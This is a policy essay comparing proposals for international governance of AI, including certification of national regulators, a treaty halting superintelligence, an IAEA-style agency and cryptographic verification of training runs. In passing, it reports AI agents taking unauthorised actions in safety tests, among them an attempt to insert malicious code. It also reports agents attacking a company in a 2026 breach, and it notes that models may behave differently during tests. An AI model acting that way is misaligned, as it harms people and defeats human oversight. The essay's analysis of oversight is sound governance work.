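*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates its own developers to an agreed minimum standard, and certify the countries that do. National regulators would deal with the companies. The scheme would not cover military AI.

Aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. If a government falls short of ICAO's standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from the United States. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from countries that neglect international standards.

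Suppose an invented country, Norland, is home to one large AI developer. Its case might go like this:

1. Norland passes a law requiring safety tests before a model's release, sets up a regulator and receives its certificate.
2. Three years later, international auditors find that the regulator has six staff and has never examined a model.
3. Norland promises to hire more people but doesn't, because it fears the developer will move abroad. The organisation withdraws the certificate.
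4. Certified countries stop importing Norland's AI products and stop selling it AI chips. Each does so under its own law.
5. The developer has lost its foreign customers and now wants a stronger regulator too. Norland hires the staff and asks for a new audit.

States would set the rules through the organisation, which would monitor national regulators and decide whether each country complied. States would enforce the rules themselves through trade bans on uncertified countries. International sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost, so Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to apply the bans as a condition of their own certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its certificate.

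The scheme also protects secrets better than direct inspection, since foreign auditors would mostly see the regulator's work. Trager and colleagues worried that some states would use a monitoring body to gain access to leading developers' technology. However, the scheme provides weaker evidence than direct inspection, because a regulator can follow every procedure and still miss a dangerous model.

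Trade bans are also harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Airport officials can easily tell where a plane comes from, but customs officers can't see whether an uncertified country's AI helped design a car part. Open-weight models cross borders without passing through customs.

The threat would be weakest against the countries most important to the scheme. If the United States lost its certificate, certified countries would have to give up American models, and their reaction to the shutdown of June 2026 suggests that few would do so willingly. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and draw others in. That is plausible if the United States is among the founders. Without it, the members would need a market so large that American developers could not afford to leave. The EU's market may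 be large enough.

Trager has since made a proposal that would require less of governments. In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, he wrote that the United States and China were unlikely to agree soon on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He instead suggested a new standards body for AI, modeled partly on the boards that oversee global finance, whose standards each government adopts on its own schedule.

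### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Other researchers think common standards would not be enough, because nobody yet knows what standard would ensure the safety of superintelligence, which they define as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it until the problem of controlling it is solved, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

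The treaty would limit the amount of computing used to train a model. The times below are for a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second.

| Operations used in training | Time needed | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10^22 | Less than 3 hours | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | 3 hours to 12 days | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | More than 12 days | Banned |

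This treaty would ban all training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train its equivalent. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce a limit on computing, governments have to know where the chips are. They would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading AI chip in 2023) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about four years to reach the banned amount of computing and two weeks to reach the amount that requires approval.

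The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model at today's banned level with too little computing to need approval. They therefore propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and informants.

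An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body coordinating inspections. The two countries would also check each other independently. The coalition would therefore help set rules, establish facts, monitor compliance and judge violations, but member states would carry out any punishment. They would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt a project, wording that seems broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike.

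This proposal is nearly as ambitious as the Baruch Plan, but the starting position is more equal. Both the United States and China have advanced developers and could stop development on the same day, so neither would have to take the risk of going first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would still give up more, because it would lose its lead.

A council of two could hardly punish one of its own members. If American leaders suspected a secret Chinese project, they might have to choose between tolerating it and leaving the treaty and trying to build superintelligence first. They might have little time to decide, because the treaty leaves existing chips in use and a government that broke it openly could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend the warning time to perhaps a decade, but Scher and colleagues judged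 that too costly and relied on inspection instead.

They also answer several broader objections:

- **A pause could wait until the danger is clearer.** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, they reply, and chips will be harder to find once they have spread further.
- **Governments could abuse the monitoring.** They accept this but think the present course is worse, since control of an obedient superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people.
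- **Society could build defences.** Some attacks may stay cheaper than any defence against them, and they give biological weapons as a possible example.

The case for the treaty depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, although a much smaller chance of extinction could still justify large sacrifices.

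The draft is also quickly becoming outdated. It controls training but mostly doesn't restrict the use of finished models, because it assumes that no existing model can do much of the work of AI research. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, says companies are already cutting humans out of AI development. A treaty signed now might therefore also need limits on running models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive.

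### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI head Sam Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that a body similar to the IAEA could coordinate the effort, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). He had made a similar suggestion in 2023. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports that between those two statements he warned that regulating too tightly could hold the United States back.

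An AI agency closely modeled on the IAEA would have inspectors to monitor compliance and a board of states to judge it. It would leave punishment to the Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, could each veto any action.

Accascina (2026) argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no presence where companies train and release it. British and American institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should go without the same assurance. Since August, the EU's members have had a right to test models through the AI Office, but most countries still have nothing comparable. Accascina expects developers to cooperate because passing a test would give them a credential.

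The nuclear bargain is a poor model for an AI agency in one respect, because it largely exempts countries that already have nuclear weapons from inspection. If an AI agency copied these terms, the United States and China could exempt themselves, and inspectors would spend their time in countries with few frontier developers.

Supporters can reply that private companies do most frontier development, so a government could open their laboratories and keep its military ones closed. American companies already let a British government institute test their models. But a UN agency would answer to US rivals as well as allies, so the US government would have much more reason to worry about what the agency's staff might learn.

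In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to lead the international inspectorate for chemical weapons, argue that governments should govern AI as they have governed other global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Nuclear weapons and infectious diseases are precedents for quite different agencies, though, since the IAEA sends inspectors while the WHO depends heavily on what governments report.

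In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. China's plan focused more on sharing technology and coordinating rules than on inspecting developers. In February 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued for international oversight guided by science and said that a few countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, responded that the administration completely rejected global oversight of AI, according to Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026).

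Some world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence at the UN in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but said the situation required practical solutions.

### What inspectors could check

Any agreement to limit AI development needs a way to detect cheating without exposing secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a method secure enough for road traffic figures might not be secure enough for the formula of Coca-Cola. Its researchers and others examined the problem in detail in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to split training among many small data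 centres with little loss of efficiency.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
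| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and governments can look for them with satellites or estimate their size from their electricity supply. But governments can't tell from either method whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

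To check a training run, Harack and colleagues would use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data has not changed. The method would work roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors from both sides examine the data centre's equipment and install monitoring devices on its network.
2. While the developer trains a model, the devices produce commitments to the data passing through and send them to the other government.
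3. The developer later brings the original data to a neutral data centre, which the two governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there check the data against the commitments. A match shows that the developer has not substituted something harmless.
5. Software then tests whether the training complied with the agreement. Only the result leaves the building.

In the earlier formula, this would raise d because each government would get an earlier warning of cheating. It would add little to L because neither would see the other's secrets. Iran's fear that inspectors might pass information to its enemies shows why this secrecy matters.

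Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the network devices within months of focused work. Some AI chips can already produce similar evidence. Building new functions into chips would take years, and rivals would struggle to trust them because checking the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

This approach has serious gaps. The commitments only cover sites that inspectors know about, so intelligence agencies would still have to find the others. Some graphics chips sold to consumers are almost as capable as specialised AI chips, and a treaty would have to restrict them or accept that some work would escape inspection. The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Militaries would be even more reluctant to take part, which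 is why the outlook for regulating weapons is so poor.

Checking that a developer followed a rule does not show that its model is safe. Inspectors might prove that the developer stayed below 10^24 operations and still not know what the model can do, particularly if it behaves differently during tests.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) also concludes that states could not be confident about compliance with rules on large-scale AI without significant progress on several research problems. Scher and colleagues would start before this progress is made, by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips, and introduce less intrusive methods as these became reliable. Verification could begin sooner this way, but it would expose more secrets in the meantime.

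Governments don't need a treaty to start preparing for inspections. Harack and colleagues recommend that they track chips and keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which future inspectors would then be less likely to see. Researchers are also studying the IAEA's methods more closely. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through them one by one.

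### One agency or many bodies

Before most of these proposals appeared, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether the world needed a single AI agency. They looked at trade, where the World Trade Organization (WTO) dominates, and at the environment, where hundreds of agreements overlap.

A central body can have more influence and give more consistent instructions. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the rules of the WTO, the central body for trade. Environmental agreements, which have no such body, have sometimes worked against one another. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of replacement chemicals called HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to fix the problem.

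A single agency is also easier for small countries to take part in, since they may be able to send experts to one set of meetings but not to ten. When there are several forums, powerful countries can move a dispute to whichever one suits them, as wealthy states did when they took negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN body that was more sympathetic to developing countries.

One argument against a single agency is that international agreements take a long time to negotiate. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. An AI agency would face the same problem with a technology that changes much faster.

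An international AI agency would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Finally, relying on a single agency is risky because if companies captured it, or if it failed publicly, governments might be unwilling to try again for years.

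Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that AI raises too many different problems for one institution, and expected a set of overlapping bodies to develop instead. Researchers writing for Brookings in 2025 likewise favoured a network over a central authority. On this view, states can join the parts they accept, try different approaches and carry on if one body fails.

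American behaviour since then supports dividing the tasks among separate bodies. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members but stayed in the network of testing institutes and agreed with China on an incident channel. If one UN agency had held all three tasks, the United States might have taken part in none of them.

Supporters of a central agency can reply that overlapping bodies have had years to fill the main gaps but have not. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, American and European authorities ran separate inquiries, and many countries had no inquiry of their own to rely on. Cihon and colleagues had recommended watching whether scattered bodies would organise themselves, and these bodies mostly have not done so to monitor developers.

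But a new agency would not remove the political disagreement behind those gaps. Cihon and colleagues warned that the problem might be geopolitical, and that a central body would then only add another layer to it. They thought a badly designed agency would be worse than none, and took no general position for or against a central body.

Whether one international body is better than several may depend on the function. Producing a second scientific report on AI takes more money and experts' time, but readers can check the two reports against each other. States and developers have a better reason to prefer a single inspectorate, because each additional one could leak secrets. That inspectorate would not also need to write standards or distribute technology.

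Cihon and colleagues suggest ways to make a central body less brittle, such as expanding it in modules, renegotiating its rules periodically and letting some expire. The IAEA developed partly in this way, since its inspections began small and governments widened them in stages.

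## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most proposals for an international AI agency would require states to delegate more than they have usually been willing to. Seventeen cases, from the Baruch Plan of 1946 to the US-China incident channel of 2026, give a rough idea of how much states will delegate.

### The cases side by side

In this table, urgency is high if a useful response must come within hours, days or weeks. Potential for violence covers only what one state could do to another by attacking it or breaking a promise. "None" means states kept every function for themselves, even if they cooperated.

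| Case | Urgency | Potential for violence | Delegated or pooled | Kept | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Low | Low | Assessing facts | The other four functions | First report in July 2026 |
| AI standards | Low | Low | Setting voluntary rules | Making them binding, and the other four | ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, but late European standards |
| Network of testing institutes | Low | Low | None | All five | Three joint exercises and shared guidance |
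| EU AI Office | Low | Low | All five, for commercial models | Military AI and most other AI systems | First formal requests for information in August 2026 |
| Bank capital rules after 2008 | Low | Low | Drafting rules | Making them binding, and the other four | First agreed in 2010, still arriving in EU law in 2025 |
| Covid-19 | High | Low | Assessing facts, declaring an emergency | Borders and medical supplies | Governments restricted travel against WHO's advice |
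| Chernobyl conventions | High | Low | Relaying warnings | Everything else | Adopted within five months |
| Central banks' swap lines, 2008 | High | Low | None, apart from the ECB's existing powers | All five | Dollars within days |
| Hugging Face breach | High | Low | None outside the EU | All five | The victim stopped the attack, and authorities investigated separately |
| Grok images | High | Low | None outside the EU | All five | Separate bans and inquiries |
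| Autonomous weapons talks | Low | High | None | All five | No binding rules after more than ten years |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Low | High | None, though the plan covered all five | All five | Deadlock |
| Nuclear inspection | Low | High | Assessing facts, monitoring, judging violations | Enforcement, and the nuclear powers' arsenals | Most countries accept checks, but Iran keeps inspectors from bombed sites |
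| US order on Anthropic's models | High | High | None | All five | Fable 5 offline for 18 days |
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | High | High | None | All five | Used in several crises |
| US-China incident channel | High | High | None | All five | Agreed in September 2026, without published rules |
| Security Council order on terrorist financing, 2001 | High | High | Setting rules | Carrying them out | Every state had to criminalise it |

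The table broadly supports the idea that urgency and violence lead states to keep control. States delegated or pooled something in four of the five cases where both are low, but in only one of the four where both are high. The exception was the Security Council's order, which the United States had largely drafted. Urgency alone divides the cases about as well as violence alone.

But this result depends on the narrow definition of violence. Covid-19 killed millions of people, Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe, and the AI Office supervises models that might help someone build a biological weapon. If these three cases count as violent too, states delegated something in five of the ten violent cases and three of the seven others, and the pattern disappears. Danger alone doesn't seem to stop states from delegating, but they are more reluctant when the danger comes from another state.

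Whether states can delegate a task depends at least as much on its function as on its subject. International bodies assess facts about AI, disease and nuclear material, and they draft rules for banks and AI management. But states have delegated enforcement only in the EU. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a similar division emerging for AI agents, in which the UN hosts discussions, standards bodies write technical requirements, independent evaluators check compliance and national governments enforce the law.

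### Four awkward cases

The weapons talks stalled despite ample time, and another decade of talks would probably not have removed the opponents' fear of losing a military advantage. Khaama Press reports that Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and someone who agrees with him might rate the urgency higher.

The swap lines, the hotline and the US-China channel were all cooperation without delegation, although the simple explanation implies that governments under pressure will act alone. Urgency seems to be a better reason for governments to refuse to wait for a vote than to refuse to talk to each other.

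EU states delegated a surprising amount of authority to the AI Office, which has binding powers over commercial models. AI standards have the same two low ratings as oversight of those models, but a standards committee has no binding powers, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring ISO/IEC 42001. The ratings therefore can't explain why the two bodies' powers differ.

Governments negotiated the Chernobyl conventions after the accident, when they had time to plan for the next one, so the next response could be both quick and agreed. They can do the same for any emergency they can foresee by agreeing on the procedure beforehand.

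### Seventeen chosen cases and 224 studies

These cases are not a random sample. Most are famous or recent, and something visibly succeeded or failed in each. Routine delegation, such as the coordination of international post, hardly appears, and neither do agreements that no government proposed. The ratings are also judgements, and hindsight may have influenced them. The cases are not independent of one another either. The same American administration was involved in at least six of them, so some of the pattern may reflect President Trump's views on international organisations rather than how states behave in general.

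A much larger body of evidence exists on a related question, whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. These covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

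Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Those on security, human rights, humanitarian crises, the environment and the sea had no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences if they break them.

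The contrast between finance and security fits what Lipson argued in 1984. The number of countries involved seems to matter too. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries tended to have larger effects, though Poirier and Hoffman call this relationship only suggestive. The two-party swap lines would fit this pattern.

The findings on treaty design weaken the case for an IAEA for AI. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while oversight, transparency and complaint procedures were not. Most proposals for an AI agency give it oversight but leave to states the enforcement that this evidence favours.

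There are three reasons not to go that far. Governments may insist on oversight mainly where they expect cheating, so treaties with inspectors may start with harder problems. "Oversight" also covers very different activities, from inspectors sealing containers of plutonium to committees reading governments' reports on themselves. Finally, the effect of a security treaty is hard to measure when its purpose is to prevent something rare. The lack of a measurable effect is still some evidence that such a treaty failed, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a treaty on child labour.

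Studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact around signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. If so, even the Global Dialogue in Geneva could do some good without adopting a rule. But governments may also sign treaties when they were going to change their behaviour anyway.

### Three rival explanations

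The important factor may be how few states hold the capability in question. A small group can reach agreement more easily, which helps to explain the hotline, the swap lines and the incident channel. The United States and China make the most powerful AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, so two governments could settle many of the issues between them.

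But a state that holds a rare capability also needs other states less. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in using it, and vice versa. Concentration can therefore explain both agreement and refusal, which makes the explanation hard to test. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed when only one state had the atomic bomb. Concentration in AI also may not last. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model that competes with the leading American ones and that its developer promised to let anyone download.

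Another possibility is that states delegate when they can check compliance. This explains why governments accepted inspectors for reactors but not for biological laboratories, and it partly explains the difficulty with autonomous weapons. It fits other cases less well. Everyone could see the Grok images, yet governments had no common rule against them. The United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran while the inspections were working. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that researchers have made progress on verifying AI agreements, but argues that they have made verification technically possible without making it acceptable to governments that jealously guard their leading models.

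The third candidate, existing institutions, fits the cases best. The EU already had a court and an executive, the IAEA had a staff and draft guidelines before Chernobyl, and central bankers had met for decades. Institutions can explain both the speed of these responses and the extent of the EU's delegation, which the urgency and violence ratings could not. But they are not sufficient. WHO was more than 70 years old when governments ignored its travel advice, and the weapons talks take place under a convention from 1980.

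Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because institutions tend to exist where states were already willing to cooperate. If the EU could oversee AI because it had a court, we still need to explain why its members had accepted a court. Fear of betrayal may be part of that explanation. It is probably better to treat institutions as making delegation easier once states are willing, and fear of a rival as the main reason they are sometimes unwilling.

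### Where international governance would help most

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) examine where international governance would bring the largest benefits, rather than what states will accept. Their paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, assesses nine policy areas on four factors.

| Factor | Illustration |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-border harm | An American company's AI agent enters an Australian government service |
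| Companies moving to lax countries | A regulator goes easy on a developer that threatens to leave |
| Uneven state capacity | Most governments cannot test an advanced model themselves |
| Need for compatible rules | A company has to repeat the same safety test for every country |

The paper finds strong benefits in five areas:

- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols
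- oversight of companies that provide computing power
- content provenance, which means recording where an image or a text came from

It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the provenance of training data, the distribution of chips, and the reduction of bias.

Bengio and colleagues use the same four factors in the 2026 Safety Report. Stephen Clare helped write both, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. The Safety Report also lists drawbacks. International coordination constrains sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and can require long negotiations between governments with different values. A country may also find it harder to adapt shared rules to its own economy and culture.

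Neither the benefits nor these costs include the danger that a rival will cheat. In the earlier formula, all four factors increase b, the gain from cooperation, but none addresses L, the loss from betrayal. A policy area could therefore score highly on all four even if no government would trust another on it. *International AI Governance*, from the researchers' own institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly lists unfair outcomes and the possibility of violence among the concerns that limit cooperation between competing states.

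The ranking is still useful because it shows where a refusal to cooperate does the most harm. It can also be compared with what governments did in 2026, at least in the four areas with good evidence.

### The ranking against events

Model evaluation is one of the areas with strong benefits, and the testing institutes cooperated on methods. Their July guidance, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. Countries with little testing capacity also wanted to learn from those with more. In April, after Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in its work. Britain planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada, among others (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security,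 minister says* (2026)).

Britain's close alliance with the United States did not guarantee it access to new models. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities considered them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

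The US government reversed the policy in October after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. The benefits of shared testing may have influenced that decision. But Britain regained only a permission, which the US could withdraw again. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Incident monitoring, another area with strong benefits, also produced cooperation without delegation, in the form of a planned US-China channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be likely to trigger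 a report.

Risk management, which ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's Code of Practice cover, fits the ranking better. Two companies can follow the same management procedure without revealing anything of military use to another country. Chip distribution, where the benefits of international governance are lower or mixed, stayed under national control, as the ranking would suggest. But the United States probably kept control of chips because they give it power over China, not because it had compared those benefits.

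Overall, the ranking was fairly good at identifying subjects that governments would discuss with each other, but bad at predicting how much authority they would give up. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that this gap will persist. It finds that no central body has the capacity or the authority to coordinate compatible AI rules, and that networks will probably continue to do the coordinating. It also suggests that countries good at getting others to recognise their frameworks could gain disproportionate influence, so states may compete even over compatibility.

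### The case for waiting

If governments see the benefits and still refuse, perhaps only a crisis will change their minds. Leicht argues that meaningful agreement before a crisis is nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own developers and needs little from other countries on AI. It would not join a Chinese proposal, and other countries would risk their access to American chips and models by joining one. Smaller powers that want rules have neither the leverage nor the expertise to insist on them.

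He also thinks there is no good time to negotiate, because governments disagree about how important AI is and each will change its mind at a different point in talks that take years. If the talks begin with copyright and end with national security, ministers will reopen whatever the copyright officials had settled. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and almost failed once politicians became interested in AI.

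But the Act passed, so it is a poor example of something impossible. Governments also banned blinding lasers and kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without waiting for a crisis. These were narrow agreements, so Leicht could reasonably reply that they are not the kind he means. His argument is strongest against ambitious treaties like the proposed halt to superintelligence.

Leicht expects international agreements on AI to be narrow and to follow some event that suddenly aligns the interests of the major powers. He compares them with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He therefore thinks researchers should prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in part at a crisis meeting. He admits that making policy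 this way is dangerous, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a settlement that angry politicians got badly wrong.

### What a crisis would need

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report from March 2026. They do not want a crisis, but think one could briefly weaken the vetoes that now block agreement. Their reading of three earlier crises suggests four conditions for success: the harm affects all major powers similarly, people agree on what happened, suitable institutions already exist, and someone has the recognised authority to act quickly.

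In their account, the 2008 financial crisis met all four conditions and Covid-19 did not, because governments argued about the origin of the virus, distrusted experts and put their own supplies first. The remaining case is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It locked files for ransom and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Chatham House reports that Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but that little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

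The preparations they recommend include:

- draft treaties in separate modules, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks
- a formal role in emergencies for the AI safety and security institutes
- technical means of shutting a model down
- private channels between governments and between experts

Three cases are a small sample, and the four conditions come from the same crises they are supposed to explain. Whether a case counts as a success also depends on whose perspective one takes. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules after 2008 and had to accept the results.

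The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out that governments negotiated the IAEA while they still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has produced no comparable shock. But the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when the shock was freshest, and the much weaker IAEA did not open until 1957. Chernobyl led to quick agreement, but only on modest duties.

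### After the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach and the incidents that followed tested both arguments on a small scale. Companies reacted first. On 27 July, two weeks after the breach ended, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies launched an alliance to build shared tools for cyber defence (Citizen Digital, *Tech giants launch open-source AI security alliance after attack*, 2026). On 30 July, a group of policy and safety organisations asked the Trump administration to investigate the breach with independent auditors, according to MeriTalk. Governments took their main steps in the autumn.

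| Date in 2026 | Step | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September | The United States restricts British access to unreleased models | American developers have to wait for approval |
| Late September | The United States and China announce an incident channel | No published duty to send a warning |
| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary commitments |
| 9 October | A US task force says developers must report security incidents | Reporting by American developers |
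| 11 October | News emerges that Britain has regained access | Developers may share models but need not |
| 16 October | Three US agencies publish practices on AI agents that exceed their limits | Voluntary |

Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the reporting announcement as part of an apparent shift by Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. The announcement was the firmest of the six steps, and it was national. The October practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, without being told to by an operator or attacker. That gives American developers a common term, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries still lack a common record of such failures.

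On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Four days earlier the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). Because its members had already delegated the task to Brussels, the EU had less reason to want another body.

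Leicht's forecast was largely accurate. The main international result was a narrow deal between two leaders, reached about ten weeks after the breach. The incidents don't fully explain the deal, since American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI safeguards in May. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

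The Chatham House account also fits, but the breach was a weak test of it because it met few of the four conditions. An American company's agents attacked another US-based company, so the harm was not shared among the major powers. People disagreed about what the breach meant, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The institutes had no mandate to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore have predicted the lack of much binding international change. Whether a much worse incident would lead to more is still unknown.

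Events in the autumn were evidence against the idea that governments lack ready-made plans. The OECD had published a common format for reporting AI incidents in 2025, but there is no public sign that any government made it compulsory after the breach. Governments may not have been frightened enough. In tests that Britain's institute reported in August, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into public software, but investigators found no resulting harm. Officials have time to prepare after a near miss, but they can also use the lack of harm as an excuse to wait.

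According to LBC, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 gave the Financial Stability Board its mandate less than seven months after Lehman Brothers failed. But the American government wanted new financial rules in 2009, whereas Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in AI.
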